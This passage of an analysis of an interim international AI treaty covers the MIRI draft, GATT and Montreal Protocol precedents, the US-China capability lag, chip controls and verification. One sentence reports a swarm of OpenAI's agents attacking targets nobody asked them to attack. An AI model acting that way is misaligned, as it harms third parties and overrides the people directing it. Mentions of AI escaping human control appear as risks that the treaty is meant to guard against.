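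The draft would also restrict research, since a cap on computation is less effective if someone finds a way to train the same model with a tenth as much. Work on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and training spread over many small sites would be monitored or banned. This is probably the hardest part to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread among private companies, a problem the drafters concede. They cite the American law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, but add that courts have never settled whether applying it to private citizens is constitutional.

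Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks. The world would give up some benefits of more capable AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and inspections could expose secrets. They accept these drawbacks because they regard even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as intolerable. A government that thought the danger much smaller would have little reason to accept them.

To put the draft into practice after signing it, each government would have to pass or amend laws so that it could punish prohibited research. An American president could not enforce the whole text at home until Congress acted. The coalition would also need inspectors who understood AI chips, and no trained teams exist for data centres like those that carry out CFE and chemical weapons inspections.

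The drafters do not expect governments to adopt all of this at once. They wrote that the political will was missing, and included a staged plan for getting from present conditions to the full agreement. Governments could also adopt part of the agreement for a fixed term, an approach Finke has examined for caps on computing power.

But the draft contains a strong argument against waiting, which is that monitoring becomes harder as models improve, chips spread and the supply chain becomes less concentrated. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much on their own, so inspectors could concentrate on stopping new training runs. By late 2026, models were doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Inspectors would now also have to check what existing models are used for, which the drafters consider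 much more difficult and perhaps eventually impossible.

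## What can an interim AI treaty do if a major AI power never joins?

The MIRI draft depends on the United States and China leading it together. If either stayed out, an interim AI treaty could still bind its members, slow their developers and organise pressure on the outsider, but it could not legally bind the outsider. Its effect would depend mostly on how far behind the outsider was and how fast the outsider could advance without the members' chips and models.

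### What the law allows

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that has not consented. A non-party takes on an obligation only if the parties intended it to and it accepts expressly and in writing (Article 35). Rights are easier to give, because the parties can presume that the non-party agrees (Article 36). Once a non-party has accepted an obligation, changing it normally requires the consent of both the parties and the non-party (Article 37).

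Under Article 38, a treaty rule can also bind outsiders if it becomes customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice because they think the law requires it. In a 1969 case on the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice looked for a practice that included the states specially affected by the rule. For frontier AI, those states are the United States and China, so a customary limit would be very unlikely to form if either opposed it.

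The UN Security Council can bind states that have rejected a treaty, because they accepted the Council's authority when they joined the United Nations. But the United States and China can veto its decisions. Even a small state can defy its orders, as North Korea did when it tested nuclear weapons five more times after the Council ordered it to stop in 2006.

A state that refuses to join a treaty can still bind itself by making a public promise. France stayed out of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and Australia and New Zealand took France to court over its tests in the Pacific. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that French leaders had committed their country by announcing that the tests would end. An AI power that disliked a treaty's institutions could make a similar promise about training runs, but this would not give other states a right to inspect.

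Provisional application changes nothing for a state that never joins. Every contracting party to the GATT had agreed to apply it, so the GATT is a good precedent for starting early among willing governments, but not for binding an unwilling one.

### Why the GATT could do without Moscow and Beijing

The Soviet Union never joined the GATT, and mainland China took no part after 1950. Their absence did the agreement little harm, partly because both had small shares of world trade. According to WTO trade statistics, the Soviet Union accounted for about 4 per cent of world exports in 1973 and China for about 1 per cent.

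GATT members could keep their tariff cuts for one another. In 1951 Congress told the president to withdraw the lower American rates from the Soviet Union and its allies, whose goods then faced the much higher duties of 1930. Rose found that members often charged outsiders the same tariffs as members, but an outsider had no right to the lower rates and could lose them at any time. Its own high tariffs also did not undo a bargain between, say, Britain and France.

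Limits on dangerous AI work differently in both respects. If members avoid building a system that could escape human control, people in every other country are safer too, and the members cannot withhold that safety from a state that contributed nothing. A single outsider that builds such a system could also undo the safety that the members' restraint provides.

| | GATT | Montreal Protocol (ozone) | Limit on frontier AI |
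|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains when members comply | Mainly members | Everyone | Everyone |
| What members can withhold | Low tariffs | Trade in the banned chemicals and some products containing them | Chips, access to models, markets |
| What one large outsider can undo | Little | A share that grows with its emissions | Possibly everything, once it catches up |

### Barrett on why states stay out

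The economist Scott Barrett has studied this problem for much of his career, mostly in environmental treaties. No world government can force states to join, so a treaty lasts only if no member would rather leave and no outsider would rather join.

A simplified version of his argument uses ten identical states. A state that restrains itself loses 3.5, but its restraint gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten take part, each gains 10 and loses 3.5, which leaves it 6.5 better off. But a state that leaves still gains 9 from the others' restraint and loses nothing.

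A treaty with four members is stable. Each member nets 0.5, and if one left, the other three would each be giving up 3.5 for a benefit of 3, so they would stop as well. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it nets 4 outside and would net only 1.5 inside. Barrett's own, more elaborate models lead to a similar conclusion, that when cooperation would do the most good, a treaty that relies only on its own benefits tends to have few members or to demand little of many.

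A trade penalty can change the result. If a state that left the full treaty also lost 3 in trade, it would end up with 6 rather than 9, less than the 6.5 it would get by staying.

AI does not quite fit this example, because the benefits of each country's restraint may not simply add together. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett distinguished problems in which every contribution helps from those that depend on the weakest participant. Smallpox eradication was of the second kind, because the disease could spread again from the last country that had it. If frontier AI is similar, a government that believes in the danger cannot gain by leaving restraint to others, because its own developers would still put it at risk. A major AI power would then stay out because it doubted the danger or expected to build the technology safely and first. Trade penalties may still influence such a government, but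 evidence about the risk could matter more.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes this harder. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran experiments in 2012 in which groups of players had to contribute enough money to avoid a collective loss. Most groups succeeded when the players knew exactly how much they needed, but when they knew only a range, contributions fell short and the groups almost always suffered the loss. Governments negotiating over AI are like the players who knew only a range, because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to become dangerous.

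### How far apart are the AI powers?

Estimates of China's lag range from about three to seven months, depending on what they compare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the score of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and measures how long ago the best public closed model reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

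The research group Epoch AI compares countries instead. Every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also estimates that open-weight models from any country have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

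These figures probably understate the lead of the best laboratories, because they cover only models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which are the ones an interim AI treaty would be concerned with.

The lag also varies by ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that these models lag further in hacking than in general ability. In July, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. Moonshot has since released a stronger model, so those scores no longer describe the gap. But Kimi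 K3 was only 95 days behind at launch by Raschka's measure, so a model can look close on general tests and still be much weaker in the abilities that matter most for a treaty.

Differences in test scores are a poor guide to how long one AI model would take to catch up with another, because the last few points near the top of a test can take months to gain. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. Even a gap that small could take months to close.

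### How much time does a halt buy?

Suppose the members stop training more capable models today, and the outsider is m months behind. If it progresses at r times the members' pace before they stopped, it will catch up in m ÷ r months.

| Outsider's lag at the start | Full pace (r = 1) | Half pace (r = ½) | Quarter pace (r = ¼) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
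| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months |

An outsider shortens the delay from a halt only if the halt lasts longer than the outsider needs to catch up (the time in the table). If the outsider is seven months behind, a three-month halt delays the world's most advanced AI by the full three months, and the outsider is still at least four months behind when members resume.

An outsider that catches up with the treaty's members is not necessarily dangerous in itself. Suppose the danger begins 12 months of progress beyond today's frontier. Without a treaty, the members would reach that point in 12 months. If they stopped, an outsider seven months behind and moving at full pace would reach it in 19 months, so even a permanent halt would delay the danger by only seven months. At half pace, the outsider would need 38 months, a delay of 26. Halving the outsider's speed therefore adds far more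 delay than a slightly larger lead would.

How fast a country outside the treaty advances in AI depends partly on what the members do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish the abilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). They think the useful question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

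In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect American restraint to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible, but the effect would shrink as China caught up, because China would then need to make its own discoveries.

Members could also slow down without stopping. If they moved at half pace while the outsider, seven months behind, moved at full pace, the outsider would catch up in 14 months. If both moved at half pace, the gap would stay the same.

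In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States could do something like this without falling behind, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American laboratory could then slow to just over half its full speed without losing ground. This advantage would shrink if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, an objection Parrack considers.

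All of this assumes that the outsider is behind. If the United States stayed out, a halt by China and Europe would not delay the most advanced models, because the United States is already ahead. The halt would mainly restrain developers that are already behind, though it might also reduce the number of dangerous developers and make racing less attractive to American companies.

### The MIRI estimates and what has overtaken them

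In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A halt by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years, until the next closest developer caught up. They added that nobody knew how far the frontier then was from superintelligence.

Six months is still within the range of estimates for China's lag, though Raschka's figure is about half that. The pace of AI progress has changed more than the lag. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. A six-month lead therefore covers more progress than it did in 2025, but an outsider with capable models of its own might also catch up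 faster than the old trend suggests.

The estimate of a couple of years now looks weaker, because a developer in a third country can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and start about three months behind the public frontier instead of building everything from scratch. No treaty can recall copies that people already have. The developer would still need many chips to train something better, so the length of the delay from a joint American and Chinese halt would depend largely on whether the two countries could stop others from getting chips. They would have a good chance of doing so, since few states could resist pressure from both.

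### The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has the best record of any treaty at drawing in outsiders. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, after at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

Within a year, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. In the early 1990s, they also banned exports of the chemicals to non-parties and imports of some products that contained them, such as refrigerators. They considered banning goods made with CFCs that didn't contain any, such as electronics, but decided this was impractical.

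A non-party could escape the trade restrictions by joining or by showing that it was complying with the limits. An AI treaty could copy both provisions. A government that rejected the treaty's institutions but stopped its large training runs would then have a reason to let someone verify that it had stopped.

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Barrett gives much of the credit to its restrictions on trade with non-members, and argues that the threat to impose them was credible because members gained by carrying it out. If they had kept trading with non-members, CFC production could have moved to those countries.

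Financial aid also helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol. China and India had refused to join without help paying for CFC substitutes. Members set up a fund in 1990, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The bargain was also unusually easy because industry was developing those substitutes, and American officials had estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost to the United States even if no other country did the same. A government that gives up more capable AI, by contrast, has no substitute to sell.

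Trade penalties for staying out of an AI treaty could also conflict with GATT rules, which still apply through the WTO. The United States and China are both WTO members, so penalties between them would need to fit an exception, most likely the one for national security. No government challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions under the GATT, but a large trading power shut out of the chip market would have more reason to complain.

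### Chip controls as leverage

The United States began restricting sales of chip-making equipment to China in 2019 and of AI chips in 2022, and tightened the rules in each of the next three years, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). CNAS also reported that smuggling had given China illegal access to advanced chips and eroded the American lead.

The export controls seem to have held back China's chips more than its models. According to a Hudson Institute analysis, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of the Chinese company Huawei, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and so has an interest in the policy, also credits the controls with helping to preserve a substantial lead in computing power. Yet Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's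 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the controls and a crackdown on distillation might increase the lag to as much as nine months.

Even nine months would be a modest result for a policy that has run for years. In the example above, though, chip controls matter most after members stop, when they keep the outsider at half or quarter pace. Their effect so far is weak evidence of how much they would slow an outsider then, because Chinese companies have been able to learn from each new American model.

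US chip controls have hardly been tested as a way to persuade China to join an agreement. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol knew what they had to do to have its trade restrictions lifted. Washington, by contrast, has restricted chips to preserve its lead and has not promised to lift the restrictions if China accepts limits on AI. A treaty could add that promise by offering supervised access to chips in return for inspections. Scher and colleagues suggest combining access to AI infrastructure and security guarantees with economic sanctions on states that refuse to join.

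*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it in second place for good, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. A threat is more likely to succeed when the deal on offer is fair, but China may see a threat to its trade as proof that the deal is unfair.

If the United States were the outsider, the members would have a different source of leverage, its supply of the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print these chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in principle slow American AI by restricting these exports, but it is hard to imagine either doing so, given how much they rely on the United States for defence.

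### Market access

Members could also ban the sale of AI services in their territory unless the developer followed the treaty's limits. This would cover companies in states that never joined, just as the EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that sell models in Europe. It would work best on companies that need foreign customers. It would not limit military projects, and customs checks would not stop downloads.

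Large states have defeated measures like this before. In January 2012 the European Union began charging airlines for the carbon emissions of every flight to or from its airports, including the part outside Europe. The EU's highest court had found the scheme lawful. China forbade its airlines to take part, and the US Congress gave the transport secretary power to forbid American airlines to do so. By November the EU had suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. The contrast with the Montreal Protocol suggests that conditions on market access are effective when most large economies are already members, and much less so when a major power organises resistance.

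### Does partial membership help or penalise the cautious?

The strongest reason to go ahead without every major AI power is that the states that would be slowing down have the most capable models, and so probably the greatest immediate risks. Amodei called for restraint after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Restraint in the United States would reduce the chance of a worse accident there even if China did nothing. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two making models safer before they reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan accordingly begins with one company, then moves to companies in democracies and leaves coordination with authoritarian governments until last, though he says the steps need not follow that order.

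Partial treaties have also held while large states stayed out. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963 without France or China. France continued until 1974 and China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, until 1980, but people everywhere were exposed to less fallout than if all five had kept testing. The analogy is limited because each cancelled test prevented some harm, while cancelling a training run may prevent nothing if an outsider carries out the same run a few months later.

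Opponents argue that cautious countries would bear the burden of making everyone safer and lose their lead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said there could be no moratorium without losing the competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead. On this view, a halt would move the decisive work to developers whom treaty members cannot inspect and who might be less careful. Researchers and investment could follow it abroad.

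Chinese critics suspect the reverse. Experts quoted by Qi in the state newspaper Global Times described the American slowdown debate as a way of containing China. But Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, written with Matt Sheehan, found that although officials pushed back, people working in technology and policy were sceptical of the idea rather than dismissive, much as in the United States. Some people in China might therefore consider a serious offer, and American restraint before the talks would make it more credible.

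Whether partial membership is enough depends on how long a halt has to last. If the outsider were three to seven months behind, members could stop for a few months without losing much strategic advantage. They could slow down for longer if the outsider had few chips. A halt lasting decades, which MIRI considers possible, would fail with a major AI power outside the treaty unless members could almost stop that power's AI progress, and nothing in the record of chip controls suggests that they could.

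Members would also need to know when the outsider was catching up. They would have no right to inspect it, and they could learn little about secret projects from public benchmark scores. If they guessed wrong, they might abandon a treaty that was working or keep to one that had already failed.

Finke suggests that an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify leaving a treaty under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. But Article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and everyone negotiating an AI treaty would foresee this one, so an express right to withdraw is safer.

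He recommends four months' notice. His example is a weaker state that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months. That period might be too long against China, because an outsider three months behind and moving at full pace would catch up before the notice ran out.

### A state outside and a company inside

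A company's refusal to comply differs from a state's decision to stay out, because the government of a member state is still bound by the treaty. That government breaks the treaty if it lets the company's refusal stand, so the company has no veto.

If the same company were based in a country that had not joined the treaty, its training runs would not break any treaty duty, so members could not accuse its government of a breach. They could still withhold chips from the company or ban its products, as long as their other agreements allowed this.

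A company could try to avoid the treaty's limits by moving to a country that hasn't joined. Members can make this harder by controlling exports of chips and model weights, and by applying their laws to their own citizens abroad. The United States did the latter in October 2022, when it began to require licences for Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips. Members would need these rules in place before the treaty started, because a developer that expected a limit on training would have a strong reason to leave before it took effect.

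Companies can also be more cautious than their governments. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, without waiting for a law or for its competitors. If the United States stayed out of a treaty, American companies could still accept the treaty's inspections voluntarily. That would give members useful information, but it would have the same weakness as other company pledges.

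## How could an interim AI safety treaty be written to bind early?

An interim AI treaty could start quickly if, like the GATT, it had two entry conditions. It would apply provisionally once a short list of named governments signed it, and would enter into force later, once a broader group ratified it. The GATT met its first condition but never its second, so an AI treaty would need a better version of the second.

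### Which governments should start it?

The short list of governments that must join before the treaty takes effect should include only those whose absence would stop the others from starting. For a limit on frontier AI, those are probably the United States and China. Each added government could block the treaty by staying out. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and it has not entered into force because some of them have not ratified it.

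The list could arguably include the governments that control the supply of chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so Taiwan matters far more to enforcement than its own data centres suggest. But China would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. The WTO avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory, and an AI treaty could use a similar formula. It would be simpler to leave the chip makers off the list and ask them to promise, in a separate agreement, to supply only customers that follow the treaty.

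The drafters also have to decide what happens if a named government misses the deadline. Under the Protocol, one refusal would have left the other seven governments unbound. An AI treaty could instead let the governments that had signed meet within two weeks and decide whether to apply it anyway. That would preserve the work already done, but it would take some pressure off a hesitant government, because it could hope that the others would restrain themselves without it.

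### An 85 per cent rule for computing power

Suppose the treaty copied Annex H and entered into force once states with 85 per cent of the world's AI computing power had ratified it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries.

As under Annex H, states with more than 15 per cent between them could block entry into force. The United States could do so alone, because the rest of the world has only 28 per cent. China could not, because it has only 10 per cent. The remaining countries have 18 per cent, so they could block it if they all acted together. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share of high-performance AI computing power in 2025 at less than 5 per cent. On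 these figures, even China and the EU together would fall just short of a veto.

China's position depends heavily on what the treaty counts, as four published estimates show.

| What the treaty counts | China's share | Left if China stays out | Could China block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the country, added since 2022 | About 10% | About 90% | No |
| Number of AI chips in the country | About 18% | About 82% | Yes |
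| Performance of known chip clusters, May 2025 | 15% | 85% | No, by the narrowest margin |
| Computing power owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Just under 95% | No |

The chip count comes from 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's research. Epoch AI also made the cluster estimate, and the ownership figure is from its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). China depends more on weaker chips, so its share is much larger when each chip counts equally. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to insist on counting chips and American negotiators on counting computing power, and the choice would decide whether China had a veto.

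### Why computing power is harder to measure than trade

The 1947 negotiators could use customs statistics, which governments already collected to charge duties. Most shipments appeared in both the exporter's and the importer's records, so anyone could compare the two. No government collects similar figures for AI computing power.

The parties would first have to agree on how to assign computing power to countries. An American company might own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese developer, and each of the three countries could plausibly claim or disown that computing power. Location is probably the best test for a treaty, because a government can inspect and shut down a data centre on its own territory. But as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, location does not show who uses the chips, since many clusters can be used remotely.

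Some chips are also hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, was about 3 per cent of the world total. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would have raised China's share from just over 5 per cent to roughly 13 per cent, not far below the share needed for a veto. China would have to admit to the smuggling to count those chips toward its share.

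Even customs records are inconclusive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

Inspectors who counted only the biggest sites would miss most of the computing power in use. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the 60 or so very large data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026 were equivalent to about 27 per cent of it. But Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing power does not go to frontier AI, so a complete count would include much that has little to do with the treaty's purpose.

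The figures would also go out of date quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, chips that existed when the treaty was signed would provide only 30 per cent of capacity after one year and 9 per cent after two. The treaty could recalculate the shares every year by a fixed method, so that they would not go out of date as Annex H's did. But a government could then gain voting weight by building data centres, and that incentive would work against the treaty's aim of slowing AI down.

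### Named states or the Paris formula?

The Paris climate agreement was to enter into force thirty days after at least 55 parties, producing at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. Governments adopted the text in December 2015, and it was in force by 4 November 2016. The formula used emissions figures that governments had already reported, so nobody could reopen the calculation.

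It worked partly because emissions are spread among many countries. To block the agreement by emissions alone, states needed to account for more than 45 per cent of the total. China had about 20 per cent and the United States about 18, so even together they could not have blocked it.

AI computing power is too concentrated for the same formula to work. The United States alone has more than 55 per cent, so it would still have a veto, while China's decision would make no difference. The treaty could enter into force with the United States and 54 countries that have no frontier developers. Raising the threshold above 90 per cent would give China a veto, but also any group of other countries with more than 10 per cent.

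Requiring ratification by the United States and China by name would be more honest and much easier to check. Governments could also require a few other ratifications, for example any ten from a list of twenty, so that no third state had a veto. Either named power could still keep the treaty provisional forever, as the United States and China have helped to do with the test ban. To prevent this, the treaty could let the states that have ratified it bring it into force among themselves after two years. A named power that had not ratified would then have only its provisional duties, and any state that found this unacceptable could leave.

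### What could be exempt?

An AI treaty could adapt the GATT's existing-legislation clause to cover models, data centres and laws that already exist, but the risks differ for each.

The case for an exemption is strongest for existing models. Many already exceed the training limits that researchers have proposed, and a treaty that required developers to withdraw them would take products away from millions of users on its first day. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) assumes that developers could keep running the models they have. The exemption should not cover further training that makes an old model more capable, or unlimited use of a model for AI research, since models now do a growing share of that work.

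If the treaty protected every model finished before it took effect, developers would rush to finish larger ones. A safer cut-off date would be the day governments announce the negotiations. Giving latecomers a later date, as the GATT did, would be a mistake here, because a state could train a very large model before joining and have it protected. Latecomers could instead submit such models for testing and ask the other members to allow them.

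Data centres need less protection, since a limit on training would not require anyone to demolish them. Existing sites could have extra time to install monitoring equipment, and companies could finish sites under construction if they registered them, but neither concession should exempt a site from inspection. Long delays would provoke strong opposition. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs the owner of a medium-sized American AI data centre about $550 million.

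The treaty could adopt the GATT panels' test from the start, protecting only laws that leave officials no choice and requiring the government to prove that a law qualifies. A constitutional rule that inspectors need a warrant would probably pass, while a general power to keep company information confidential would not. The government would also have to list each protected law when it signed and say when it expected to change that law. Unlisted laws would have no protection, which would prevent the surprises exporters faced under the GATT.

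A rule against moving backwards would shrink these exemptions. After the 1984 ruling on American copyright law, a government that had brought an exempt law closer to the GATT could not later restore the old version. An equivalent rule for AI models would ban developers from loosening control over them. A developer could keep selling access to an exempt model on its own servers but could not publish the weights, because nobody could recall the copies.

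The drawback is that governments and companies may avoid experiments they cannot undo. For example, a government might hesitate to test a stricter licensing rule. The treaty could allow trial measures if the government announced an end date beforehand. The ban on publishing weights would also favour companies that keep their models closed, and governments that support open models would object. They might accept a ban that covered only the most capable models.

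### Which checks could start on the first day?

Scher and Thiergart concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical inspections could start immediately, but that most of the other methods they examined needed years of research. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that no chips are removed, though the main obstacle is getting legal permission to enter.

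| Check | When it could start | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips and data centres | First day | Agreed definitions |
| Chip counts and cameras | First day | Access to sites and trained inspectors |
| Protected channels for whistleblowers, and interviews | First day | Legal protection for those who speak |
| Resident auditors at AI companies | Within months | Recruitment and rules on secrets |
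| Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | After minor technical changes | Access to the equipment |
| Secure processors that check what a chip does | Perhaps two years | Design, testing and fitting to existing chips |
| Rerunning a sample of declared work | Later | A data centre that both sides trust |
| Chips that report their own location | Later | Better protection against tampering |

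The timings for auditors and for the first three checks are partly a judgement about practice, since nobody has set up such a system. The technical entries follow Scher and Thiergart, who wrote in late 2024, and some of the later checks may arrive sooner than they expected. Tavenner writes in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American officials are increasingly interested in location checks as a way to catch smugglers. The technology could therefore be ready before a treaty needs it.

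Limiting the data that flows between groups of chips is the most promising early technical measure. A large training run constantly passes results between thousands of chips, while answering a chatbot's users requires very little traffic. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The operator could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model, and inspectors would not need to see the operator's code.

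Counting chips does little to reveal prohibited research. Scher cites a finding that about half the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100 chips, and the MIRI draft would let anyone keep up to 16 of these chips outside monitored sites. Checks on research would therefore have to rely mainly on people, such as whistleblowers and inspectors, and Scher lists several precedents. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. The United States has stationed inspectors full-time at its nuclear power plants since 1978.

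Scher informally guesses that a criminal ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. It assumes that enforcement is credible, which it might not be in the first months. An interim treaty should probably start with limits on large training runs, which inspectors can check now, and leave most restrictions on research until governments have built the means to enforce them.

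### Is sixty days' notice enough?

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used in training. If developers achieve 40 per cent of that in practice, the length of a training run in days is its total number of operations divided by (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400).

| Size of run (operations) | With 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours |
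| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 289 days | 29 days |

These figures leave out preparation and later stages of training, but they show that a state with a large data centre could exceed MIRI's upper limit in an afternoon. Sixty days' notice would prevent this only if the state had to fulfil all its duties, including submitting to inspections, until the last day. The other states would then have two months to negotiate or prepare training runs of their own. Without continued inspections, the departing state could start early and finish before its notice expired.

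Building a data centre takes far longer. Getting from approval to running chips typically takes about 24 months in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The first phase of OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas took 13 months. Governments would not accept a notice period long enough for Germany to build a large site from scratch. But a limit on training leaves existing data centres in place, so a member that already had one could resume the restricted training as soon as the treaty no longer bound it. Construction times would matter much more if the treaty also stopped states from building data centres.

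An AI treaty could copy the GATT's two notice periods for withdrawal, sixty days during provisional application and six months after entry into force. The shorter period makes it less risky for a government to start applying the treaty before its legislature has voted, and the longer one gives the other parties more security once that government has ratified.

### Finke's five-year proposal

Finke proposed a more detailed timetable in July 2026. His agreement would last five years and limit the computing power used for training. Meanwhile, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier, with four months' notice,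 because of extraordinary events.

The main idea is to postpone the hardest question, which is how safe AI development has to become before a limit can end. Finke thinks nobody can specify that yet. He gives the example of a system that hired testers failed to completely break in about 3,000 hours. When its developer opened the challenge to the public, several people completely broke it within five days. A treaty that used the first result as its standard would have ended the limit too early.

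Finke took the two-stage design from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which governments agreed to do research before they agreed on cuts. AI is moving too fast to follow that sequence, so his limit would apply from the start, and only the conditions for relaxing it would come later. He also considered using only a time limit, but that would not depend on whether AI had become safer, which he considered the most important test.

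His argument for four months starts from the fastest data centre construction so far, and he notes that about a quarter of the 86 agreements in one study had shorter periods. Four months is therefore not unusually short for an agreement, but his example was unusually fast compared with the typical construction times above. The fastest gigawatt-scale project he found in the planning stage was due to take 12 months.

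Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, partly because the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty is an awkward precedent because it allowed parties to leave. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936. A major power would be unlikely to sign an AI treaty it could never leave, and one that felt trapped might break it.

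The larger weakness is that if every party has to approve the new conditions, a state that wants the limit to end can refuse to agree to them and then refuse to extend the term. Finke accepts that full agreement may be too much to expect and suggests letting a smaller group of parties decide. Five years is also a long time in AI. At the recent rate of growth, world computing capacity would increase almost 400-fold in that time, although a treaty would presumably slow that down. As data and algorithms improve, AI could also become considerably more dangerous during the term without anyone breaking the rules.

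A five-year term has the practical advantage of being longer than an American presidential term. An agreement that expired after a year or two could become a bargaining chip in every election. A sensible adjustment would be to keep the five-year term but require a review every six months, with power to lower the limit.

### Avoiding both a permanent interim and a gap

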